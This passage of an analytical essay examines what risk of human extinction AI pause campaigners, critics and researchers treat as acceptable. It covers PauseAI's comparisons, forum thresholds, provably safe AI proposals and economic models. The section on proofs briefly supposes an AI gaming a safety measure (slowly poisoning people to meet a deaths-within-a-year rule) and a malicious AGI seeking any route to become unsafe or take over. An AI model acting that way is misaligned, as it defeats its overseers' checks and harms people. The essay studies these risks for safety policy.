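Scher and colleagues reject waiting. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous one exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. AI chips would also have spread further by then, making a halt harder to enforce. These objections are strong if dangerous AI is only a few years away, but if it is decades away, an immediate halt would deprive people of many years of benefits that the Conditional Treaty would let them keep.

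The Existential Risk Observatory would also permit some systems that PauseAI would not. It left several problems outside the treaty's scope, including extreme inequality and the geopolitical risks of a superintelligence that does what its owners intend. An institute that was satisfied about misuse could therefore approve such a superintelligence even if a single company owned it, which PauseAI would reject because it demands democratic control.

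### Aguirre's five tiers

A ready-made scale of risk would help the institutes, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) contains something that looks like one. It sorts AI systems into five tiers by autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The opinions are his own, though he calls them compatible with the Institute's.

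His lowest tier covers AI that is weak in all three respects, which anyone could build and deploy freely. A company with a system strong in two would need national authorities to approve a safety case showing that the risk of major harm was "below authorized levels". For an AGI strong in all three, the company would also need approval before training, and its safety case would have to guarantee that the risk stayed below those levels.

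Aguirre gives no number for the authorised levels and does not say how many deaths make a harm "major", so his tiers have the same gap as the Conditional Treaty. But he shows that someone can demand a guarantee without demanding zero risk, because developers under his tiers have to guarantee only that the risk is below a limit.

The numbers in Aguirre's tiers are limits on computing. The top tier covers AGI that takes more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train or runs at more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. Aguirre would prohibit such systems until countries agreed to lift the cap. His training cap is far above what GPT-4 needed. It is a thousand times higher than MIRI's because he relies on safety cases and strict legal liability to restrain companies below the cap.

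An international agency could raise the cap if it judged that doing so was safe, which Aguirre suggests might require "provable safety guarantees". He is less strict about liability, where a company could avoid the harshest rules by proving that its AI was safe or by producing a risk analysis that found "a negligible level of expected harm". Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so this condition also sets a threshold without giving a number. Aguirre would let humanity go beyond the limits altogether if it had "strong safety guarantees" and had held "a meaningful global dialogue". The October statement set similar conditions seven months later.

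Under his plan, a pause could also end for a reason unrelated to safety. The American government would first ask companies not to exceed the cap and urge other countries to do the same, warning that it might lift its own pause if they refused. American companies could then resume because China had kept building, at a time when the danger was probably growing.

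## What probability of extinction do campaigners themselves call unacceptable?

PauseAI never says how small the extinction risk would have to be for its pause to end, but its FAQ includes an example of a risk that is plainly too high. PauseAI asks readers to imagine being invited on a test flight of a new aeroplane that the engineers think has a 14% chance of crashing. It then asks, "Would you enter that plane?" and adds that all of us are boarding the AI plane right now.

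### The 14% aeroplane

AI researchers estimate a roughly 14% chance that AI will end in a disaster nobody can escape. Campaigners argue that people shouldn't accept that risk, since no sensible person would board a plane with the same chance of crashing.

The plane comparison is a strong argument against accepting a 14% risk, but it doesn't show that small risks are unacceptable. It works because readers already know which planes they would board, and most people who would refuse a plane with a 14% risk still fly on holiday. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as about 1 in 30 million. Anyone who would refuse the first plane but board the second has a threshold somewhere between those two risks, but the range is wide because the first risk is about four million times the second.

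PauseAI would not need its plane comparison if it held a zero-risk standard. Shortly before the comparison, it points out that none of the AI safety researchers in one survey put the chance of a very bad outcome at 0%, and under a zero-risk standard that alone would make the risk unacceptable.

PauseAI gives the 14% as the mean estimate of AI researchers in general, and 5% as their median. The mean is close to that of the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that Stop AI also cited, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports as 14.4% for the next 100 years. One of several versions of the survey question asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.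 Disempowerment can leave people alive, so part of PauseAI's 14% may reflect outcomes other than extinction.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the survey's questions. He argued that such wording promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited replied. But PauseAI's case doesn't depend on the exact risk estimate, since hardly anyone would board a plane with even a 5% chance of crashing.

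A bigger weakness of PauseAI's plane analogy is that it leaves out what passengers gain by flying. A healthy person gains little from a test flight, but a patient with a fatal disease might agree to an operation that kills 14% of patients. People who hope AI will cure them may see their situation as closer to the patient's. They could still object to imposing the risk on everyone without consent.

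By September 2026 the comparison had reached the mainstream press. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, had put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares this to Boeing's head of safety announcing one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. Hubinger's estimate suits the comparison better than PauseAI's 14% because it is specifically about extinction and covers a stated period. Axios adds, though, that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Aircraft engineers would normally base such an estimate on test results.

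### Russian roulette, and who is gambling

PauseAI makes a second comparison on its website, in PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*. It ranks well-known people by their estimates and puts everyday and not so everyday dangers among them. Ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette come between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety. If the player spins a six-shot cylinder before each pull, the chance of dying is:

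1 − (5/6)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 84%.

One trigger pull in Russian roulette, at about 17%, ranks just below the estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A year of weekly BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs and buildings) ranks lower, and the yearly risk of a shark attack is at the bottom.

Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, is also on the list. According to a note beside his name, "the remaining 60%" consists largely of "we can pause", which puts his p(doom) at 40%. His estimate therefore already includes the chance that his own campaign succeeds, and would presumably be much higher without a pause. PauseAI as a whole is less certain of disaster than Stop AI was when it claimed more than 99%. On a page for Australians, PauseAI writes, "We don't claim to be 100% certain".

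The large numbers in the list are meant to show that serious people think AI is about as dangerous as a loaded revolver, which is a claim about present risk. The shark example at the bottom even suggests that small risks are acceptable, since people who know about sharks still swim in the sea.

But PauseAI ends the page by telling readers that, whatever their own p(doom), they probably agree that "we should not allow AI companies to gamble with our future". Taken literally, this includes Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, who puts the probability of doom below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid strike. If the statement applies even at his estimate, it seems to treat any risk of extinction as unacceptable.

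The consent objection is a better explanation. If your neighbour gambles your savings at a casino without asking, he has wronged you even if his odds were excellent and he makes a profit, because the money was yours. On this reading, the important words are "allow", "companies" and "our", and the odds don't matter. PauseAI uses the same language in its FAQ, which says that building AGI requires "all of us to allow these companies to gamble with our future".

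"Gamble" can also mean taking a reckless risk, since people don't say that a commuter gambles with her life by catching the bus. PauseAI may have chosen the word because it covers both complaints, that the risk is too high and that the public hasn't approved it. That makes it a good slogan, but it doesn't show whether PauseAI would object to a tiny risk that the public had approved.

Elmore has come closer to answering that question. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she said that companies should have to prove to "the people of earth" that their technology is safe. She would prefer to spend perhaps a century trying every way of making AI safe before building it. If humanity then voted to take the risk, in a truly representative worldwide discussion, she would "feel a lot better about moving ahead".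 She described this as her own preference, which others need not share, and didn't say how large a risk the voters could accept.

The interviewer asked whether a century without advanced AI would leave people exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics. Elmore thought that rushing to build AGI was much riskier than any of them. But she said that if aliens were certain to arrive in a year and kill everyone, "maybe it would be worth a mad dash". The case is extreme, but it shows that she objects to AGI today because she thinks the risk of rushing to build it outweighs the risks of going without it.

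### One in 10,000 for each new model

Joseph Miller gave a much more precise answer. In the spring of 2024, while recruiting for PauseAI's protests, he posted an essay called "Why I'm doing PauseAI" on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader asked what level of risk would make him willing to unpause AI, and Miller replied that a chance of extinction of about 1 in 10,000 for each new GPT model would be acceptable, given the benefits.

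That was also roughly Miller's guess for GPT-5, which didn't exist yet. He would have been content for OpenAI to release it and then pause. PauseAI's proposal would have stopped GPT-5 unless its safety could be guaranteed, so Miller was asking for less than the organisation he was promoting. In the essay, he had called it a failure that people were taking such "gambles" at all, but he was still willing to accept this one.

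Weighing the benefits, Miller thought that curing ageing was worth some risk and that AI might one day reduce other threats to humanity. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30. On that figure, a new model would offset its own 1-in-10,000 risk if it cut the pandemic risk by 0.3% of its size. Miller would have accepted a higher AI risk if there had been a concrete plan for achieving such a reduction, but he suspected that AI would increase such threats before it reduced them.

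He also saw that the risks from each model add up. If producing the benefits took twenty new models, the total risk would be about 1 in 500.

Another reader found the answer "wild", because GPT-5 would have to be worth at least 800,000 lives, the expected deaths at that level of risk. A third person defended Miller, arguing that any comparison of threats to the whole of humanity involves enormous numbers of lives on both sides, so a big number on one side proves little. This defence is sound if AI really does reduce the other threats, but Miller himself doubted that.

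Somebody else argued that 800,000 was far too low because it left out disasters that kill only some people. He assumed that deaths from GPT-5 would follow the same statistical pattern as deaths in wars and arrived at 67.6 million. The trouble is that his formula has a minimum of 25 million deaths, so it treats a disaster on that scale as certain and leaves only its size in doubt. GPT-5 has since come out, and nothing of the kind happened. (His general point is fair: a model with a small chance of killing everyone probably has a larger chance of killing a few million.)

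One commenter put GPT-5's risk of causing extinction, or of passing a point of no return, at about 1% and called that unacceptably high. The commenter and Miller could have the same threshold, since Miller would also have rejected a model with a 1% risk, which is a hundred times his limit. They disagree about how dangerous GPT-5 was. Its harmless release doesn't settle who was right, because both thought it was at least 99% likely to be harmless.

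The reader who had questioned Miller was a critic of pausing, and someone asked him the same question. He answered off the cuff that he would accept a pause if the chance of doom from AI were above one in three, which is over 3,000 times Miller's figure. He attached several conditions, one of which was that a pause should be judged by how much it would reduce the risk, rather than by how high the risk is.

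In another discussion on the forum, he said he would not support a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, because people would wait longer for cures and prosperity. He might campaign loudly for the delay if it cut the risk by 10 points. By this standard, there is good reason for a pause that would lower the risk from 12% to 2%, but not for one that would leave it at 40%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks a related question more formally, namely what probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth.

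Campaigners seldom separate the level of risk from the effect of a pause, probably because they assume that a pause would remove most of the danger. A supporter who accepted a 1 in 10,000 risk and a critic who accepted 1 in 3 could both want a pause if they shared that assumption. The critic had attended a protest against Meta's approach to AI safety, although he wasn't sure afterwards that he should have gone.

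Miller said that the post was just his view, and that PauseAI had no single point of view and no set of beliefs that people must hold to take part. He expected its main organisers to agree that GPT-5 was very unlikely to end the world, but didn't know whether they thought the risk was acceptable. His 1 in 10,000 therefore isn't PauseAI's threshold, but it does show that a person can campaign for PauseAI while openly accepting a small risk of extinction.

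### Is 1% too much?

In a forum discussion of criticisms of PauseAI, one supporter called a 1% risk "totally unacceptable". He reached the figure by combining a 10% chance that AGI arrives within five years with a 10% chance that it then kills everyone. His own estimate was far higher, at about a 90% chance of doom if anyone built AGI. Like Scher and colleagues with their "only" 10%, he argued from a low figure that sceptics might accept.

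His reason was that no other industry would be allowed to impose such a risk. He cited drugs, nuclear power and aviation, and said that anyone who accepts 1% from AI should, to be consistent, want to scrap nearly all regulation of nearly everything. He is right that 1% is high by such standards. Spread over five years, it comes to about 1 in 500 a year, which is twenty times the risk of death that Britain's nuclear regulator calls unacceptable for a member of the public. But those industries are legally allowed to operate at lower levels of risk, so anyone who wants AI companies to meet the same standards is asking for a threshold.

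A critic replied that regulators work with statistics about real accidents, while the supporter had merely multiplied two guesses. This is only partly right, because nuclear regulators also set limits for accidents that have hardly ever happened, and must use models to estimate the odds. The critic's better objection was that a 1% risk of catastrophe also seems plausible for climate change or natural pandemics, yet hardly any environmentalist wants an immediate pause on all industry. The supporter answered that governments were already doing a lot about climate change. If so, he accepts that a 1% risk can call for something short of a halt, at least when people are working to reduce it.

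A separate open poll on the Effective Altruism Forum included the question "At what P(doom) is it unacceptable to develop AGI?" The median answer was 1%. But only five to seven people answered each of the poll's last three questions, including this one, so a couple more votes could have changed the result substantially. The respondents were also self-selected and did not necessarily support a pause.

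The poll's comments are more useful than its median answer. One person would tolerate a p(doom) of up to 80%, but he explains that most of this "doom" is a fairly mild loss of power to machines that might go on to cure diseases and end poverty. About 80% of those who answered the question on definitions did not count disempowerment as doom. Two people who both answer "1%" may therefore be rejecting quite different outcomes.

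Another commenter rejected the question, writing that asking for an acceptable p(doom) is morally the same as asking what percentage of the world's population you are willing to kill in expectation. He called both a million and a billion expected deaths "monstrous". A million expected deaths corresponds to an extinction risk of 1 in 8,000, only slightly above Miller's limit. He added that nobody may "unilaterally" decide to risk killing everyone, and the poll's author asked whether a vote by the United Nations would make a 33% risk acceptable. This is a good question for anybody who makes the consent objection, because they must accept either that the size of the risk also matters or that a majority may vote to expose the minority to a greater risk of death than Russian roulette.

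### A case for refusing every new risk

The argument closest to a zero-risk standard is in *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI. Its author doesn't claim to represent PauseAI, Stop AI, ControlAI or any other campaign, so the post is evidence of one person's view.

The author argues that anyone who accepts a risk of extinction once, for some benefit, can be talked into accepting it again, and that enough repeated risks make extinction nearly certain. People must therefore refuse all further risk at some point, and they have to do it now because a refusal put off once can be put off again. The author compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. A player who spun the cylinder each time would have about a 1-in-83-million chance of surviving, and a larger prize wouldn't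 improve those odds.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can draw a line today without drawing it at zero. If they agreed never to take more than a thousand such risks, each no greater than one in a billion, the total risk could never exceed one in a million. The author might reply that nobody would stick to this rule, because after the thousandth risk someone would make a very persuasive case for another. That may be true, but people could break a rule of zero just as easily, since they would only have to be persuaded once.

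One reader also questioned whether the risk would be repeated after a success, since a company that builds a safe AGI might thereby protect humanity from later dangers. The same reader still favoured a worldwide pause of many decades, because they thought literal extinction from anything other than AGI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Even this author makes two exceptions. Building more powerful AI would be right if it convincingly lowered the overall risk of extinction, for example by helping to prevent nuclear war. It could also be right if the alternative were a fate worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. After another reader objected that humanity already faces some risk, the author changed the title and agreed that the right question might be whether *increasing* the probability of extinction is reasonable. With these exceptions, the author's position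 still forbids adding to the total risk for ordinary benefits such as growth or medicine. That is very strict, though less so than a zero-risk standard, which would rule out the exceptions too. It would have forbidden the first nuclear test if physicists had still seen a chance that it would ignite the atmosphere.

### What the public would accept

Surveys about AI and extinction usually measure how likely people think extinction is, not how much risk they would tolerate. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, asked respondents to rate how likely AI was to cause human extinction "in the next decade or two" on a slider from 0% to 100%. They then rated how "impactful" extinction would be for society, from negligible to catastrophic, and chose whether to speed up AI progress, maintain it, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. A person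 who chose the pause might have been rejecting a 50% risk or a 1% risk. The slider moved in steps of one percentage point, so nobody could have entered Miller's 1 in 10,000.

An Australian survey came much closer to asking how much risk people would tolerate. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues surveyed 933 Australians, and their technical report is dated November 2025, according to UQ's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). As Noetel paraphrases the results, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to human life, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

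Even the aviation answer allows some risk, because planes do crash. Noetel puts deaths on commercial flights at about 150 a year. For eight billion people, an extinction risk of about 1 in 53 million a year would cause the same number of expected deaths. The respondents didn't do this calculation, and some probably just meant "very safe". Others might want a stricter limit for extinction than for plane crashes, because nobody would be left afterwards.

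The question about the 1% risk is the most informative because it offers people something in return. Half of them turned down an enormous benefit, which suggests that companies may struggle to win the public over by promising longer lives. But the other half did not refuse, and those who did might have accepted the same offer at a risk of 0.01%. "Catastrophe" is also broader than extinction. Noetel's examples include biological weapons and nuclear strikes, which many people could survive, so respondents might well have been stricter about a risk of extinction.

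Support for the ten-year delay is harder to interpret because the respondents were comparing a 0.5% risk after a delay with a 5% risk without one. Even a person who accepts no risk would prefer 0.5%, though that is still 1 in 200 and should not satisfy anyone who wants AI to be as safe as flying.

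## Does demanding proof of safety amount to demanding zero risk?

PauseAI wants powerful AI to be "provably safe" before anyone builds it, and critics reply that nothing powerful ever will be. If they are right, a campaign can demand zero risk without ever mentioning it. Their argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can prove that a powerful AI carries no risk.
2. PauseAI would forbid anyone to build one until somebody has such a proof.
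3. So the pause would never end.
4. A pause that never ends, however small the risk becomes, is a zero-risk standard in practice.

Critics usually make only part of this argument. One complained that PauseAI hasn't said how much understanding would end its pause, or how researchers could reach it without powerful models to study. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) want a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research, but they raise a related worry in *Automation and its Discontents*. If workers who feared for their jobs kept such a ban in place for decades, they might stigmatise or outlaw alignment research too, preventing the progress needed to lift the ban safely.

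Some of the strongest support for the first premise comes from people who are afraid of AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes that even if engineers could build a safe system, they could not prove it was safe. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Stop AI starts from much the same premise and openly concludes that the ban should be permanent. The critics think this conclusion discredits the demand for proof.

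If a proof of safety has to rule out all risk, the first premise is surely true, but by that standard nobody can prove that even a toaster is safe. The argument works only if PauseAI wants that kind of proof, and researchers who work on provably safe AI mean something else by "provably safe".

### What a proof of safety would prove

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call a system provably compliant if it provably meets "certain formal specifications". A formal specification is a requirement written precisely enough for a computer to check, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without valid credentials. Under their proposal, developers would attach a proof to each program, and powerful chips would not run any program without one.

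Proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker only 300 lines long. People could therefore have an untrusted AI write a program and prove it safe, then check the proof themselves. The AI could not prove something false, however clever it was.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) develops the idea further. Its co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Stuart Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In the paper, a guarantee of safety has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

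One of their examples is an AI that designs DNA sequences for medicine. The world model would relate molecules to diseases, and the specification would exclude sequences that people could use to make a pathogen. For each new sequence, the AI would have to verify that the risk of harmful use was below a cautious limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a risk threshold throughout. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and want at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure. That bound may be zero, but only "relative to the world model". They say society should ideally decide what level of risk to accept through "collective deliberation". Tegmark and Omohundro likewise want researchers to learn how to prove that bad outcomes have probabilities "below specified limits".

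Someone who uses the phrase in this technical sense can demand provably safe AI and still accept a one-in-a-billion risk. In that case, the critics' second premise is false, because the proof that would end the pause would not have to show zero risk. PauseAI has never said whether it uses the phrase in this sense or to mean zero risk.

### What could still go wrong

Even a flawless proof leaves some risk. The first weak point is the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the apparently simple rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. People disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. Engineers can replace harm with something easier to measure, but a capable AI may find ways to satisfy the measure while still doing harm. For example, if the rule counted only deaths within a year, an AI that poisoned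 people slowly would satisfy it.

The world model can be wrong as well, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what this does to a guarantee. Suppose the verifier proves that an AI will never break its specification over *n* steps, but at each step the model has a chance of up to ε of being wrong. The proof then justifies only this much confidence that the AI will behave:

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>

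If ε is one in a million and the AI takes one step a minute, the proof guarantees a 99% chance of safety over a week but only 59% over a year, even if the proof itself is correct. The real risk could be much lower, because an error in the model needn't cause an accident. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the AI for short periods and switching it off when the model's predictions start to fail. That requires a safe way to switch it off, which even a self-driving car on a motorway lacks unless it has a backup driver.

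Hackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In one kind of attack, a program reads the same row of memory cells so many times that bits in the neighbouring row flip. A proof about the software doesn't protect against this if the engineers who wrote the proof assumed that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that detect tampering and erase their own secret keys, but they concede that an attacker with enough energy could probably destroy any device.

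Somebody would therefore still have to decide whether the remaining risk was small enough. A person who accepts no risk would have to reject even a provably safe AI, so anyone who would end a pause for such an AI accepts some risk, perhaps without realising it.

### Would the proof ever arrive?

The critics can still make the weaker claim that the pause could be permanent even if PauseAI wants only the technical kind of proof, because researchers may never produce one for a powerful AI.

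Recent research gives them some support. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) think that provable assurances about advanced AI would be the most dependable, but acknowledge that no current method provides complete guarantees. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the nonprofit SaferAI, conclude in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that engineers cannot yet verify AI as they verify traditional machines. Companies train a model on data instead of assembling it from parts they understand. A general-purpose model can also do so many things that nobody can list all the accidents it might cause, and researchers can't safely test for a catastrophic loss of control by letting one happen.

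Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI working on how to control future AI, ranks nine kinds of evidence for safety in *Principles for the AGI Race*, from mathematical proof at the top to "vibes" at the bottom. He says proof is impossible because nobody knows how to specify the risks from AI mathematically. He also doubts that anyone will have a theory of AI good enough to calculate the risk precisely, as physicists can for nuclear reactions.

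Tegmark and Omohundro were more hopeful in 2023, partly because AI was getting better at mathematics. One system had proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard collection in 2020, and another proved 82.6% two years later. AI has continued to improve at proving theorems, but this solves only part of the problem. Somebody still has to specify what "don't drive humanity extinct" means and build a trustworthy model of a world with eight billion people.

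Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to take over the world would need an accurate understanding of that world, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate world model must be possible too. But people can't read or trust an understanding that exists only inside a dangerous AI. The verifier also has to rule out every plan that would work, while the AI needs only one.

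Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look "far too messy" to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI would then rewrite those methods as ordinary software that people could verify. If this worked, the pause might never end for neural networks but still end for AI built as verifiable software. The critics' third step overlooks this possibility. However, Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI. They would prefer to have a second AI extract the knowledge from the first, but the methods for doing this were still at an early stage when they wrote.

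They also argue for waiting for a proof, however long it takes. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have a limited number of possible states, so if there is no proof that a system is safe, there must be some way for it to become unsafe. A powerful and malicious AGI would look for a way to do so and use it. This is a good reason to distrust informal assurances about a machine that may be cleverer than its inspectors. But a proof may exist and be far too long for anyone to find. If none exists, the theorem implies only that a failure is possible, not how likely it is, and the failure may depend on a coincidence that will almost certainly never happen.

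Even if nobody ever proved AI safe, it would not follow, as critics conclude, that demanding proof means demanding zero risk. A regulator who accepted any risk below one in a million would still approve nothing if nobody could measure the risk that precisely. This could have happened with ControlAI's "acceptable level" of 2023.

Researchers are far from being able to measure a risk as small as one in a million. To estimate the chance of a disaster, Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the probability that an AI has a dangerous capability by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that the misuse causes harm. They recommend broad bands instead of exact figures. If each of the three numbers is ten times too low, the estimate is a thousand times too low, so a risk of one in a thousand would be estimated at one in a million. Until the evidence improves, an AI company would notice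 little difference between a regulator who accepts a risk of one in a million and one who accepts no risk.

### Guarantees in other industries

Campaigners can point out that other dangerous industries must already show their products are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same requirement for AI developers above some level of risk or capability. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to US drug approval, in which a company must "prove" to experts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug meets safety standards.

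The comparison with drugs and aircraft helps the campaigners answer the charge of demanding zero risk, because both industries operate under safety standards that allow some risk. The FDA approves drugs with known and occasionally fatal side effects if the benefits to patients are large enough. At aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would suffer one failure that prevented a safe landing every 20 years, on average.

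Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory has since cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade, but not to zero. Critics could also cite this history, since engineers learned partly from the bridges that collapsed, though campaigners would answer that nobody can learn from an extinction.

Touzet and colleagues looked at how five sectors manage catastrophic risks: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and military submarines. All five estimate the likelihood and harm of a wide range of accidents. They also choose a few severe accidents and require a guarantee that the system will survive them, however unlikely they are. The operator of a nuclear reactor, for instance, must show that the core would survive a sudden loss of coolant even if the worst possible fault in a safety system happened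 at the same time. An airliner must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the most critical moment of take-off.

Institutions differ in how much they rely on probability estimates. Banks rely mainly on them, with occasional tests of whether they would survive a severe recession. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not allow probability estimates as evidence when it certifies a submarine, because nobody can verify them. Engineers have to produce measurements and test results instead.

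Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs both methods too. They also write that some harms are so severe that the probability of their occurring "*must* be zero". This is a zero-risk standard, but it doesn't follow from what they found in the five sectors. An airliner that passes the engine test will survive losing one engine but might not survive losing both. In 2009 an airliner flew into a flock of geese over New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. Everyone aboard survived because the pilots managed to land on the Hudson River. SUBSAFE aims for "maximum reasonable assurance", which leaves room for doubt. The guarantees cover only the accidents that somebody thought to list. The nuclear industry learned this at Three Mile Island in 1979, when several faults and human errors combined in a way that this kind of analysis had struggled to predict.

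Touzet and colleagues call for urgent research into provably safe designs and leave it to policymakers to decide how much risk to tolerate. They also describe a system in which regulators would compare each AI's estimated risk with a limit set in advance. They do not conclude that any AI that might cause extinction should be banned, although that would follow naturally if the probability of extinction must be zero and nobody can verify that AI is safe.

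### Should the limit depend on the benefits?

A fixed limit can give odd results. If the limit were one in a million, a regulator would reject an AI that cured cancer at a risk of 1 in 900,000 but approve a useless one at 1 in 1.1 million. Koessler and colleagues think that anyone setting a limit for AI must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safety measures, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

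Saunders would prefer developers to show that the risk was below an acceptable level, however useful the AI was. He fears they won't understand AI well enough to do so, and expects that people will have to compare risks with benefits instead. Because that comparison also requires an estimate of the risk, he asks for a wide margin. Benefits perhaps ten times as large as the risks might be enough, but 1.1 times would not. He has no firm limit for extinction risk, but thinks that a 1 in 1,000 chance of igniting the atmosphere would probably have been too high for the first nuclear test.

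Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, showed how much the answer depends on what people value in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. They can stop whenever they like, keep their higher incomes and face no further risk. He assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year. People should then continue using AI for as long as:

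growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

At first the left side is 10 and the right side is 6, so it is worth starting. The left side stays at 10, but the right side rises as people get richer, because they value their lives more and a little extra income matters less to them. They should stop when the right side reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, doubling someone's income makes the same difference whether they are rich or poor. If it is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much good any amount of money can do them.

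| Gamma | When to stop using AI | Income by then | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | After 2.4 years | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

Reasonable people could disagree about gamma, and in this model the acceptable risk ranges from 2% to 33% depending on its value. Even the lowest figure is far above anything regulators allow elsewhere. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side of the comparison falls to 5, and people should never start using AI, whatever gamma is. So a person who carefully weighs the benefits can still conclude that AI should be banned entirely.

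Jones also considers an AI that improves medicine. If it halved the death rate, even people with a gamma of 2 or 3 would accept a one-off extinction risk of roughly 25%. They would be risking their lives for the chance to live longer, so it would hardly matter how little they cared about getting richer.

The first assumption campaigners would reject is that people can stop using AI. If nobody can turn off a superintelligence, people can't use it for 4.5 years and then stop. Jones also offers the growth and risk figures as illustrations, not measurements.

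In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die of something. In his simplest calculation, he counts only people who already exist and supposes that superintelligence could raise their remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to 1,400. On those assumptions, building it increases their average life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below 97%. Bostrom still favors waiting if a short delay would make superintelligence much safer, and he finds that a brief pause just before the end of development is often best.

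### Waiting and consent

The campaigners first reply that the benefits of AI can wait, because humanity can cure cancer in 2050 instead of 2035 but can't come back from extinction. One PauseAI supporter asked a critic what risk of death he would accept for a chance at immortality, and whether his answer would be the same for a game of Russian roulette.

Waiting has victims too. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so delaying a complete cure by ten years would lead to at most about 100 million deaths, or 1.25% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by more than 1.25 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 14% and thinks ten years of research would halve it can easily justify the wait. But if the risk were already down to 1 in 10,000, the delay could lower it by at most 0.01 points and would lead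 to far more deaths than it could prevent.

Counting future generations makes a delay easier to justify, because they will have the cure whether it comes in 2035 or 2050, but only if humanity survives. If a hundred future people count for every person now alive, the delay needs to cut the risk by only about 0.012 percentage points. Eliminating a 1-in-10,000 risk would cut it by 0.01 points, which would not quite justify ten more years without a cure. "Benefits can wait" is therefore a strong reply when the risk is large, but it gets weaker as the risk shrinks.

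The consent objection doesn't weaken in this way, because it doesn't depend on the odds. Bostrom's patient can agree to the operation, but nobody has asked the eight billion people he represents. Jones's model also leaves out individual consent. One planner picks a single gamma for the whole world, so someone who would accept only a 2% risk may face the 33% that suits somebody else. The gains may also go mainly to a few companies and countries, while everyone shares the risk of extinction.

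Consent can't require every person to agree, or no airport could be built. People who live under a flight path never individually agreed to the risk, but their government limits it, can tighten the limit and answers to voters. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies start setting risk limits of their own, though they regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set them.

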